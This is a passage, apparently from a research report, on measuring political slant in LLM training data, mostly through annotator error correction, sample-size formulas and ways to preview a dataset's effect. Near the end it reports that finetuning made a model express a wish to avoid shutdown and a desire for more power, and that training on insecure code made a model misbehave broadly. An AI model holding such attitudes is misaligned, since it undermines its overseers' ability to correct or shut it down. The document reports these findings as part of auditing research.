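Llama labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles in the rated news set as left and 5.5% as right. If it made the same mistakes on 300,000 neutral web documents, it would label 42,300 of them left and 16,500 right. Those mislabelled documents would make up 19.6% of the sample, more than three times the share of political documents that the team found in Dolma. Their left-to-right ratio would be 2.6 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 in Dolma.

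The error rates from news can't apply to Dolma, because they would produce more political labels than Llama gave. The rates must be lower on web text, but nobody can tell from the news articles how much lower. If the rates of false left and false right labels were both 30% of what they were on news, a wholly neutral corpus would get 4.2% left labels and about 1.7% right ones, almost exactly what the team reported for Dolma.

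The documents labelled political in Dolma are probably not all mistakes. The neutral news articles were about politics and public affairs, which makes them easy to mislabel, while most neutral web text is not about politics. For the revision, the team sorted 30,000 documents labelled neutral into topics. The largest group was casual conversation, followed by Python code and arithmetic. Only 658 documents, or 2.2%, were about government and elections. If Llama wrongly labelled documents as left at the same rate in that 2.2% as in the news articles, and made no such mistakes elsewhere, false left labels would make up only 0.3% of the corpus. The true figure is probably higher because other groups also contain some politics, but all of Dolma's left labels could be false only if about 30% of its documents were as hard to label as political news.

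Errors of this kind explain even less of the largest ratio. Only 0.12% of OLMo 2's example answers were labelled right-leaning. If all of those labels were false, and false left-leaning labels outnumbered them 2.6 to 1, errors would account for about 0.3 percentage points of the 1.5% labelled left-leaning.

The newer annotators' mistakes were also split more evenly between left and right. On a set of 2,923 news articles, Qwen3.5's published scores imply that it wrongly labelled about 93 articles left and 105 right, and Gemma 4's imply about 90 left and 63 right. Mistakes like these would not create a large left-leaning excess, so the finding that these corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text looks fairly reliable. The size of the excess is less certain, and an auditor who wants to know it has to measure the annotator's errors on the corpus itself.

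The revision partly addressed this. To test the stance annotator, two people labelled 200 documents from Dolma for each policy issue. But the team chose documents close in content to one of the issues, so the sample can't show how often an annotator finds political content in a random web page.

### Lists of outlets and domains

An auditor can also check a corpus without an LLM annotator by matching its web addresses against a list of news outlets with known leanings and counting the documents from each side. In the first version of the work, between 84% and 87% of the matched documents in Dolma, Dolmino and RefinedWeb came from left-leaning outlets. After weighting, the shares fell to between 59% and 65%.

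The weighting divided the ratio of left to right by about 3.7 in all three datasets, as would happen if the list had 3.7 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning entries and the team corrected for it. The correction makes sense if the list is lopsided because its compilers missed right-leaning outlets. If the web has more left-leaning outlets, the correction removes some of the imbalance the auditor wants to measure. The revision reports unweighted shares of 80% to 86%. Both versions show a slant in the same direction as the labels.

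The method covers very little of a corpus. Only about 1% of the Dolma sample came from an outlet on the list. It also misses copied text. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents matching Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. A list can show that a source is present, but presence alone doesn't show how much of the corpus the source makes up. According to Lantern, which makes software for bypassing internet censorship, a 2025 study searched Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training corpora, for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found content from 325 of them.

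An outlet's average leaning is also a poor guide to any one article. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measured the slant of about a million articles from some 100 American outlets and estimated that 70% of the variation in slant lies within outlets. At both the *New York Times* and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's average. If a developer kept only the most conservative *New York Times* articles in a corpus, an outlet list would still count them as left.

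### Correcting the count

If the auditor knows how often the annotator errs, the correction for missed and false matches in a fact pool works here too. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With p as the share of documents labelled left, s as the share of left-leaning documents that the annotator finds and f as the share of other documents that it wrongly labels left, it becomes

corrected share = (p − f) / (s − f)

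Take Dolma's 4.2% and 1.5%, and suppose that s is 66% for both sides, as it was on the news articles. The values of f are invented:

| False left labels | False right labels | Corrected left | Corrected right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 |

Both rows start from the same labels. A difference of two percentage points in one error rate and half a point in the other is enough to turn a slight excess into a large one. (The formula treats each side separately. If the annotator often mistakes left for right, the auditor needs the full table of errors for all three labels.)

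When f is larger than p, the formula gives a negative share. The error rates from news, for example, give Dolma a left-leaning share of −19%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, sets such results to zero. In an audit it is better to treat them as a warning that the error rates come from the wrong kind of text, because the correction assumes that the annotator errs at the same rates on the corpus as on the texts where the auditor measured its errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply when s and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference.

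Counts of rare labels are especially hard to correct. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and harm to fetuses in police reports of car crashes, counts cases that occur in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, false positives outnumber true cases unless the classifier is almost perfect. Right-leaning texts were about as rare among OLMo 2's example answers. The study therefore corrects the count only within a subset of reports where cases are about a thousand times as common. An auditor could do the same by first selecting documents that mention taxes, abortion or elections, but would miss slanted documents that use none of the chosen words.

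### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

The safest way to handle annotator errors is to have experts label a random sample of the corpus being audited. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced one of several newer methods that use the expert labels to correct the machine's average without assuming anything about how the machine errs. The auditor takes the machine's share for all the documents it labeled and subtracts its average error on the ones that experts also labeled.

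Suppose an LLM annotator labels 4.2% of 300,000 documents as left-leaning. Experts then read a random sample of 2,000 of these documents, including 84 that the annotator labelled left-leaning. They agree with 44 of those labels and find 16 left-leaning documents that the annotator missed, for a total of 60. In the sample, the annotator therefore overstates the left-leaning share by (84 − 60)/2,000, or 1.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4.2% gives a corrected estimate of 3.0% for the whole corpus.

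Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with Rogan–Gladen and with a tuned version that relies on the machine labels only as far as they predict the expert ones. Their formulas give these margins for the example:

| Method | Estimated left share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 4.2% | ±0.07 points |
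| Expert labels alone | 3.0% | ±0.75 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.0% | ±0.99 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0% | ±0.73 |
| Tuned version | 3.0% | ±0.60 |

The machine labels alone give a very precise but wrong estimate. Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the machine labels, which fits Chen and colleagues' proof that its variance is always larger than that of prediction-powered inference in large samples. The tuned version is worth about 1,150 extra expert labels, which is useful, but the auditor still has to read a couple of thousand documents. A more accurate annotator would save more expert labeling.

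Auditors often want to know more than a single share, such as whether recent documents lean further left than old ones. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method for such questions. In one of the paper's simulations, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. This happens when labeling errors are related to the variable under study, for instance if the annotator misreads old documents more often than recent ones.

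Their method gives every document a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the machine label and other features of the document. R is 1 if an expert read the document and 0 if not, Y is the expert's label, and π is the probability that the auditor picks the document for an expert to read. If π is 1 in 100, g is 0.2 and the expert labels the document left (Y = 1), the corrected label is 0.2 + 100 × 0.8, or 80.2. That value makes no sense for one document, but the corrected labels are right on average because each document an expert reads stands in for about 100. The auditor then analyses the corrected labels as if they were real ones.

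An auditor can send the experts more of the documents labelled political, as long as every document in the corpus has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. The method doesn't work if the experts' documents come from outside the corpus, so ratings of news articles can't be used to correct the labels on a web corpus.

Experts make mistakes too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second layer, in which ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert settles the labels for a random part of it. In their experiments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels contained some useful information. The expert must sometimes check documents on which the annotators agreed. Braghieri and colleagues brought in a third person only when their two raters disagreed about the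 direction of an article's slant, which happened 6% of the time, so this check would miss any mistake that both raters made.

### Slant in the annotator

*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) notes that language models usually lean left-liberal, and that an annotator's fixed lean can under-represent some people's view of a text. A left-leaning model can find too much left-leaning text or too little. Llama labelled too many neutral articles left, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 recognised only half of the left-leaning articles but about 70% of the right-leaning ones, mostly because they called left-leaning articles neutral. The team therefore thinks its revised figures may understate the left-leaning share.

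Models also tend to avoid strong labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that every model it tested on political stance softened strong judgments towards neutral. Like other labelling errors, this softening shrinks the measured slant if it affects both sides equally and distorts it otherwise. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared expert and LLM labels of political news and estimated how much an article's sentiment towards a topic affects its perceived ideology. Models without finetuning regularly exaggerated the effect. Chatterjee concludes that LLM labels may be reliable for the existence and direction of an effect, but not for its size.

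Finetuning an annotator on expert labels improves its ratings. When Braghieri and colleagues finetuned Google's Gemma 3 on 3,033 expert-rated articles, the correlation between its ratings and the experts' rose from 0.50 to 0.71. They also removed each outlet's name from the text, much as Card and colleagues had done for their students.

Experiments on people support this kind of blinding. Austrian researchers showed human coders the same political statements with different party names attached. The coders rated statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the far-right FPÖ, while the names of the two centrist parties made no difference. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) later adapted the experiment for language models, showing each model 200 statements with each of four party names and with none. An auditor can run the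 same test in an afternoon, using the names of news outlets or think tanks instead of parties. If the model's labels change with the name, the auditor should remove names from the corpus sample before labelling it.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the result depends on how the auditor combines their labels. In the 2026 revision, a document counted as political if either Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 called it left or right and the other called it neutral. This rule catches more slanted documents but also includes both models' false alarms. Individually, the models gave a political label to 10.3% and 9.0% of the neutral news articles, so together they must have mislabeled at least 10.3% and perhaps as many as 19.3%. Requiring both models to agree would reduce false alarms but miss even more of the left-leaning texts. With either rule, the auditor still needs expert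 labels for documents from the corpus.

The experts should come from both sides. Braghieri and colleagues' two raters both described themselves as weakly liberal, and their ratings may have passed that lean on to every annotator that other researchers tested against them. Somewhat reassuringly, the finetuned model's ratings of 512 articles correlated at 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels each have one member from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. But the correlation would be the same if the model rated every article half a point too far to the right, so it can't rule out a constant shift. As with a fact pool, the auditor should report the result separately for left-leaning and right-leaning experts.

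### Neutral documents in a slanted set

Even perfect labels would not reveal the tax dataset's slant, because labeling, like fact-checking, evaluates each answer separately. An expert should call any one of the answers neutral, so the audit would find no left-leaning or right-leaning documents.

The annotator's instructions make this outcome more likely. In the revised work, the prompt for policy stances allowed "support" or "oppose" only when a text's stance was explicit or strongly implied. That rule is sensible for classifying documents, but it misses evidence that favors one side without stating support, such as a finding that a tax cut raised investment. About 94% of the Dolma sample was classified as neutral, and the count would not reveal an imbalance in the facts those texts reported.

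An auditor can detect some of this slant by asking the annotator which side of a named dispute would be more likely to cite the finding a text reports, instead of whether the text is slanted. For the tax dataset, a good annotator would label 150 findings "supporters of lower taxes" and 50 "opponents". The auditor would have to measure the errors on this question separately and compare the three-to-one mix with a reference. On a web corpus, the auditor would also have to choose the disputes in advance, so the result would cover only those disputes.

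## How small a slant an audit can find

A sample of labelled documents will nearly always be somewhat lopsided, even if the corpus isn't. If 100 political documents are drawn at random from an evenly divided corpus, the chance that 55 or more favour a given side is about 18%, the same as the chance of getting 55 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The auditor therefore needs a rule for when to report a slant. Any such rule will sometimes report a slant that doesn't exist, which is a false alarm, and will sometimes miss a real one. Statistical power is the probability that the audit detects a slant of a given size when it exists, so a test with 80% power misses one such slant in five.

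Researchers usually start by setting the false-alarm rate at 5%. With 100 examples, they then report a slant only if at least 61 favour the same side. A corpus with a true split of 55 to 45 would pass that test more than six times in seven, so a pass is weak evidence that the corpus is balanced.

### How many examples a test needs

Let p be the true share of one side among the examples that favour either side. To test whether p differs from one half in either direction, with 5% false alarms and 80% power, the auditor needs

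n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

examples. This is a special case of a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a 55 to 45 split, n is [(0.980 + 0.419)/0.05]², or about 783. (An optional correction for small samples raises this to 803.) As a rule of thumb, n is 2 divided by the square of the distance from one half, so a tilt half as large takes four times as many examples.

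Most documents favour neither side. In the Dolma sample, Llama labelled only 5.7% as left or right. At that rate, the auditor has to sample about 13,700 documents to get 783 labelled left or right.

An LLM annotator can easily label that many. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, who produced the Dolma labels for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), had 17,434 political documents, enough to detect a split of about 51 to 49. As a check, they compared samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents and got nearly the same shares, 4.1% left and 1.5% right in the smaller sample and 4.3% and 1.6% in the larger. This shows that sampling error was small, but not that the labels were right, because the same annotator labelled both samples.

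The calculation also assumes the auditor knows the reference exactly. If the reference is another dataset that the auditor has to sample too, detecting a gap between 55% and 50% takes about 1,565 examples from each.

### Noisy labels and shared sources

If the annotator flips 20% of the labels at random, the side with 55% of the examples keeps 80% of its own and gains 20% of the other side's. Its measured share is then 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2, or 53%. Detecting a 53–47 split takes about 2,180 examples, nearly three times as many as before.

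A larger sample makes up for random labeling errors, but it makes a false alarm more likely when the errors favor one side. Suppose a corpus is evenly split, and the annotator mislabels 10% of the right-leaning documents as left and 6% of the left-leaning ones as right. The measured share of left-leaning documents is then 52%. With 783 examples, the test gives a false alarm about 20% of the time. With 10,000, it does so 98% of the time. The auditor has to correct for these lopsided errors with expert labels, because adding more examples doesn't remove them.

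Documents from the same source tend to resemble each other, so 20 articles from one newspaper carry less information than 20 from different newspapers. If every document from a source were identical, 20 would be worth no more than one. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, which deals with the same problem in patients who share a clinic, warns that ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

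D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of documents from each source and ρ is the correlation between documents from the same source. With 20 documents per source and a correlation of 0.3, D is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7. The auditor then needs about 5,250 examples from 262 sources, instead of 783 examples. Taking more documents from each source hardly helps, because the auditor would still need 235 sources even with an unlimited number of documents from each.

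A correlation of 0.3 between articles from the same outlet is plausible for news. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that 70% of the variation in slant lies within outlets, which leaves 30% between them and implies a correlation of 0.3. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, measured slant in more than nine million American newspaper articles. Among journalists who changed employers, the outlet explained 20% of the variation, the journalist 8%, and the tendency of journalists to work at like-minded outlets another 7%. Two articles from one outlet would therefore have a correlation of a little under 0.3 if different journalists wrote them, and about 0.35 if the same journalist wrote both. These figures are for a continuous slant score, and the correlation between simple left or right labels is probably lower.

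Sources also differ in size. Stevenson's version for unequal groups is D = 1 + [(CV² + 1)b − 1]ρ, where b is now the average number of documents per source and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by b. If the standard deviation equals b, D rises from 6.7 to 12.7. A web corpus could easily be more uneven than that, since Ceron and colleagues found that two blog hosts, BlogSpot and WordPress, supplied more political documents than any other domain.

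This matters if an auditor picks websites first and then takes 20 documents from each, or wants to draw conclusions about how the developer chose the sources. An auditor who draws documents one by one at random and only wants to know the mix in that corpus can ignore it.

The table treats each complication separately. The last column assumes that 5.7% of documents favour a side.

| Corpus | Measured split | Examples needed | Documents to sample |
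|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 783 | 13,700 |
| 55 to 45, with 20% of labels flipped | 53 to 47 | 2,180 | 38,200 |
| 55 to 45, with 20 examples per source | 55 to 45 | 5,250 | 92,000 |
| Even, except for 1% that is one-sided | 50.5 to 49.5 | 78,500 | 1.4 million |

The factors don't simply multiply when complications occur together. For instance, random flips also hide some of the resemblance between documents from the same source, so a corpus with both problems needs about 6,600 examples, rather than the 14,600 you would get by multiplying 2,180 by 6.7.

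### Slant in one corner of a corpus

The last row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose 1% of the political documents in a corpus all take the same side in one regional dispute, and the rest are evenly divided. The overall share is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01, or 50.5%, and the auditor needs about 78,500 examples to distinguish it from 50%.

Checking each topic separately takes far fewer examples. If the auditor sorts the political documents into 100 topics of equal size, a handful of examples from each is enough to reveal the one-sided topic. In a balanced topic, six out of six examples fall on the same side only 3% of the time, but across 100 topics that still means about three false alarms per audit. The auditor can instead require 12 out of 12, which happens in a balanced topic once in 2,048 attempts. That takes 1,200 examples in all. If the annotator flips 20% of the labels, the auditor needs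 about 50 examples per topic, or 5,000 in total, which is still a small fraction of 78,500. This approach works only if the auditor's topics match the ones that are slanted.

An audit that tests many topics at once has the same problem. With 20 independent topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by the number of topics and test each at 0.25%. Detecting a 55 to 45 split then takes about 1,490 examples per topic instead of 783.

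Two common corrections are less strict. Both start from each topic's p-value, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if the topic were even. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging topics until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged topics. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flags the k topics with the smallest p-values. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest are above 0.05, Holm flags one topic and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Holm is the better choice when the results will support a public accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for a first screen that people will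 follow up by reading the examples.

Either correction has to include every topic the auditor tested. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies these corrections to all comparisons by default, so that users can't correct only for the ones they report.

### Choices made after seeing the data

An auditor can also run many tests on a single topic without noticing. Three references, two annotator models and four prompts give 24 possible analyses of the same data, and an auditor who tries several and reports the most striking result has a false-alarm rate much higher than 5%.

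Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of annotator and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and several prompts each, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They then compared the conclusions with those from trusted labels, mostly made by people. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of the cases where the trusted labels showed none. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%. At least one combination also reversed the direction of the difference in 68% of the cases where the trusted labels did show one.

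Even with the best models, honest researchers also got false positives in about 26% of the cases where no difference existed, when their tests should have allowed 5%. Classifying ideology and frames was among the most error-prone tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better, but Baumann and colleagues found that accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

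Using only 100 human labels cut false positives to around 10%, but power was low, since 100 examples can reliably reveal a slant only when the split is about 64 to 36 or wider. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels, such as design-based supervised learning, lowered false positives to the intended level but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

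The choice of statistical test also matters. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) presents a method for auditing collections of face images. The method uses three tests, which can disagree about the same data, and takes the majority result. It is designed to allow more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because too many false alarms might put companies off using it. An auditor working for a regulator might prefer fewer misses, even with more false alarms.

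The best protection is to fix the analysis before opening the dataset. The auditor writes down the two sides, the reference, the topics, the annotator models and prompts, the test and the sample size, and leaves a dated copy with someone else. Baumann and colleagues recommend running every model and prompt on the list and reporting all the results. Readers can then see, for example, that five of six planned combinations show a tilt to the left and one shows no tilt, and judge the evidence for themselves.

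An auditor who can't plan every test in advance, for instance because the dataset's topics are unknown, can explore one random half of the data and test the resulting ideas on the other half. This loses little sensitivity in a web corpus, but in a finetuning set of 200 examples it raises the smallest tilt the test can reliably detect from a 60/40 split to a 64/36 split.

### Finetuning sets of 50 to 200 examples

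With 50 examples, the formula gives about 69 to 31 as the smallest tilt an audit can reliably detect, which is slightly too low. To keep false alarms below 5%, the audit must require at least 33 of the 50 examples to fall on one side, and the tilt must then be a little over 70 to 30 for an 80% chance of detection. Yet training sets of 50 to 200 examples have shifted GPT-4.1 on topics the examples never mention.

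A test on 50 examples can miss a partial tilt, but the sets that shifted a model leaned the same way throughout. In the 50 answers of workplace advice by Graham and colleagues, the consultant's outlook is the same whether the question is about hiring, performance reviews or conflict at work. An annotator that recognised the lean could establish it from six answers. An annotator might not recognise it in polished advice about performance reviews, though, and more examples wouldn't help. Graham and colleagues didn't test sets with a partial tilt, such as 60 left-leaning answers to 40 right-leaning ones, so nobody knows whether the tilts that a test on 50 examples misses are large enough to shift a model.

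An auditor can also read all 50 examples, which removes the sampling error. If 30 favour lower taxes and 20 favour higher ones, the dataset is split 60 to 40, assuming the labels are right. The model will train on exactly those examples, so a significance test would add no information about their content.

The auditor still can't be sure how the developer put the set together. A developer who chose each example's side by tossing a coin would get a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time, so the split is poor evidence of a biased selection rule. This matters if the auditor wants to accuse the developer of bias or predict the next batch of data. Similarly, Gentzkow and colleagues had a nearly complete record of what members of Congress said, but treated it as a sample of what each party was likely to say, because chance affects which phrases a speaker uses.

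### Testing an audit with planted slant

The formulas assume that the labels mean what the auditor thinks they mean. An auditor can check the whole audit by running it on datasets with a known slant.

One team would build many small datasets from a pool of verified facts, such as the 400 findings on tax. For each dataset, it would set the probability that an example favours lower taxes at 50%, 55%, 60% or 75%, then draw findings at random. It would also build sets that tilt the other way, and sets with evenly selected findings but slanted framing. Some of the unslanted sets should differ in tone or subject, to test whether the audit mistakes those differences for political slant. A second team, which doesn't know how many sets are slanted, would audit them and record whether it judges each one slanted, in which direction and by roughly how much, before learning the answers.

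The results to report are the detection rate for each size of slant, the false-alarm rate, and how often the audit got the direction wrong. For sets of 200 examples, the basic test should flag roughly these shares:

| Odds of favouring lower taxes | Flagged with perfect labels | Flagged with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 30% | 13% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 75% | nearly all | 99% |

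An audit that does much worse than this probably has an annotator that can't tell which side a finding helps.

Measuring an audit's detection rate takes many datasets. With 50 datasets at one level of slant and a true detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. If an audit raises no false alarms in 12 unslanted datasets, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 such datasets without an alarm.

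No published study appears to have tested an audit on accurate data with a planted political slant. The nearest precedent is *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose screening method flagged 15 of 24 datasets with a planted social bias and none of 12 neutral ones. Gentzkow and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated speeches. They held partisanship constant and let the amount of speech vary as it had in reality, so any trend in the estimates would have been false. This kind of simulation tests the statistical method but not the accuracy of the labels.

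Researchers have also run blind audits of models with planted preferences. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the hidden preference was for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. In about 25% of sessions, the automated auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. If ten sessions were independent and each had a 25% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error would be 94%, so a rule that flags a model after any positive session would flag almost every model. *Distill to Detect* instead counts how often separate sessions find the same preference. This helps, but the nuclear energy result was also fairly consistent, and an auditor would need to compare it with results from unaltered models to recognise it as an artefact.

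### Detectable and important

A large enough sample can reveal a tilt too small to matter. With a million examples that each favour one side or the other, the test can detect a split of 50.14% to 49.86%. In a more realistic case, Boxell and colleagues estimate that if American newspapers drew on equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans, the average article would move to the right by only 0.04 standard deviations. About 4,900 independent articles would be enough to detect that shift.

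Small samples create the opposite problem. If 28 of 50 examples favour one side, the result is not significant, but the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from 42% to 70%, which includes both an even split and a split of more than two to one. To claim that a dataset's tilt is small, the auditor has to choose a limit in advance, such as 55 to 45, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. If the corpus is truly even, the auditor needs about 1,050 examples to have an 80% chance of showing this.

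No experiment has established what the limit should be. The shifts that Graham and colleagues measured varied with the base model and with whether they mixed in generic answers, so a 55 to 45 split might matter for one model but not another. If an auditor reports the interval as well as whether the dataset passed, a developer whose model is more easily swayed can apply a stricter limit.

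## Predicting a model's shift before training it

An auditor can test how a dataset will affect a model by exposing a model to the data in a way that uses less compute than the real training run, then checking whether its answers change. Measuring the dataset's slant doesn't reveal this effect. The test requires no fact pool or list of frames, but it does require a control, because a model's answers can change for reasons unrelated to slant.

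### Five examples in a prompt

The test that needs the least compute involves no training. Graham and colleagues picked five question-answer pairs at random from a finetuning set and put them in GPT-4.1's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's question. They presented the pairs as the model's own earlier answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They then asked it the same questions they had asked the finetuned models, and repeated the test with five different draws.

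The table gives the shifts on their scale, where negative numbers are moves to the right. (Their scores for the trained models vary a little between comparisons, so these don't exactly match the figures given earlier.)

| Source of the examples | Questions | Five examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics set | Economics | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Right-leaning economics set | Ten other topics | −0.01 | −0.21 |
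| Left-leaning economics set | Economics | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Left-leaning economics set | Ten other topics | +0.15 | +0.21 |

On economics, five examples reproduced 70% to 80% of the shift caused by training. On other topics, this preview worked well for the left-leaning set but failed for the right-leaning one. With the right-leaning set, it moved answers on criminal justice 0.07 to the left, while training moved them about 0.3 to the right. An auditor who relied on the preview would have expected the right-leaning set to affect little besides economics.

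The preview's success on the left-leaning set may be partly luck. Putting five of the snobbish classical music lover's answers in the prompt also moved GPT-4.1 to the left on other topics, but training on that set moved it slightly to the right. Perhaps such prompts encourage the model to voice opinions, and GPT-4.1's own opinions lean left. An auditor could check by running the preview again with five balanced answers and subtracting the resulting shift from the original one.

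The preview also did badly on the food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine. Training made the model's answers to new food-safety questions more credulous by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while five examples in the prompt made them more credulous by only 0.10.

Graham and colleagues tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. One contains 600 short answers in which an AI says that it is conscious. After training on a mix of these and ordinary answers, GPT-4.1 expressed 20 related attitudes, such as wanting a memory or disliking being shut down, 31.5% of the time on average. With ten of the examples in its prompt, the untrained model expressed them 27.4% of the time. Telling it to pretend to be conscious gave 82.3%, so real examples are a much better preview than a description of the persona. Some individual predictions were far off. The model expressed a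 desire for more power 87% of the time in the preview, compared with 51% after training, and sadness at the end of a conversation 2% of the time, compared with 24%. The average error per attitude was 14 percentage points.

The other dataset contains insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. On eight test questions, the model trained on this dataset averaged 87.8 for good behaviour, while the model that only saw examples in its prompt averaged 94.2. Graham and colleagues treat this result as expected, since a few examples in a prompt can't undo a model's safety training, but an auditor relying on the preview would have missed the problem. A shift in the preview is a good reason to look harder at a dataset, but finding no shift is weak evidence that the dataset is safe.

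### Adding a dataset's average activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use these numbers to imitate the effect of training. They run the original model over all *n* examples in the dataset, record the activations *h* at each layer *l* after the last token of each example, and take the average:

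h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σ hₗ(xᵢ)

Then, while the same model answers a test question, they add a multiple of this average to its activations *a* at every layer:

ãₗ = aₗ + α·h̄ₗ

The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. The prediction is the share of answers that show the behaviour in question:

P = average over test questions x of Φ(M(x; ã))

Here M(x; ã) is the model's answer with the altered activations. Φ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour, such as naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader, and 0 otherwise. Averaging should keep whatever the examples have in common, including patterns too faint to notice in any one of them.

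Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets designed to promote pandas, New York City, Reagan and the United Kingdom. People and language models had screened out every example that seemed related to its dataset's target. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
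| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

A keyword search and an LLM judge, GPT-4o, found nothing in any of the four datasets. Screening had already removed what such methods can find, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks.

For Reagan, the method correctly predicted a rise in preference, but only about a seventh of the actual increase. For New York City, it predicted a rise, but the preference fell sharply after training. Training the control on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, slightly below the level after training on the slanted data. The prediction is therefore more defensible as a description of the data, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how the finished model will answer.

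A bigger problem is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means the highest rate, the method could never have predicted a fall, because one of the values tried, α = 0, leaves the model unchanged. The predicted rate also varies widely with α. With 32 of the Reagan examples, it was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense. An auditor would have to fix α in advance, perhaps by tuning it on datasets whose effects are known. Wang and colleagues also counted small changes as no change, using a threshold that varied by model and task, so their results don't give a clear false-alarm rate.

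On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training. As few as four Reagan examples were enough to raise the rate to 15.6%. But every example in these datasets came from a source with the same bias. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures, which they say would be harder.

Let *F* be the average activations for findings that favour lower taxes and *A* the average for findings against. The tax dataset has 150 findings in favour and 50 against, so its average is 0.75F + 0.25A. An evenly split dataset would average 0.5F + 0.5A. The difference is 0.25(F − A), half of what a wholly one-sided dataset would give. It is also a small part of the tax dataset's average, which mostly reflects what all the answers share, such as their subject and format. Subtracting the even dataset's average before adding the rest would remove the shared part, but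 nobody appears to have tried this on accurate data with a slant.

An auditor could also look for political slant in a model's activations. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used text from Congress to find a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates the two parties. A randomly chosen Republican text lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Pushing the model's activations along it changed what the model wrote and sometimes reversed its stance. An auditor could easily calculate a dataset's average position along the same direction. But a direction learned from Congress may miss slant in academic prose, just as a list of congressional phrases does.

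### Training a small model and a control

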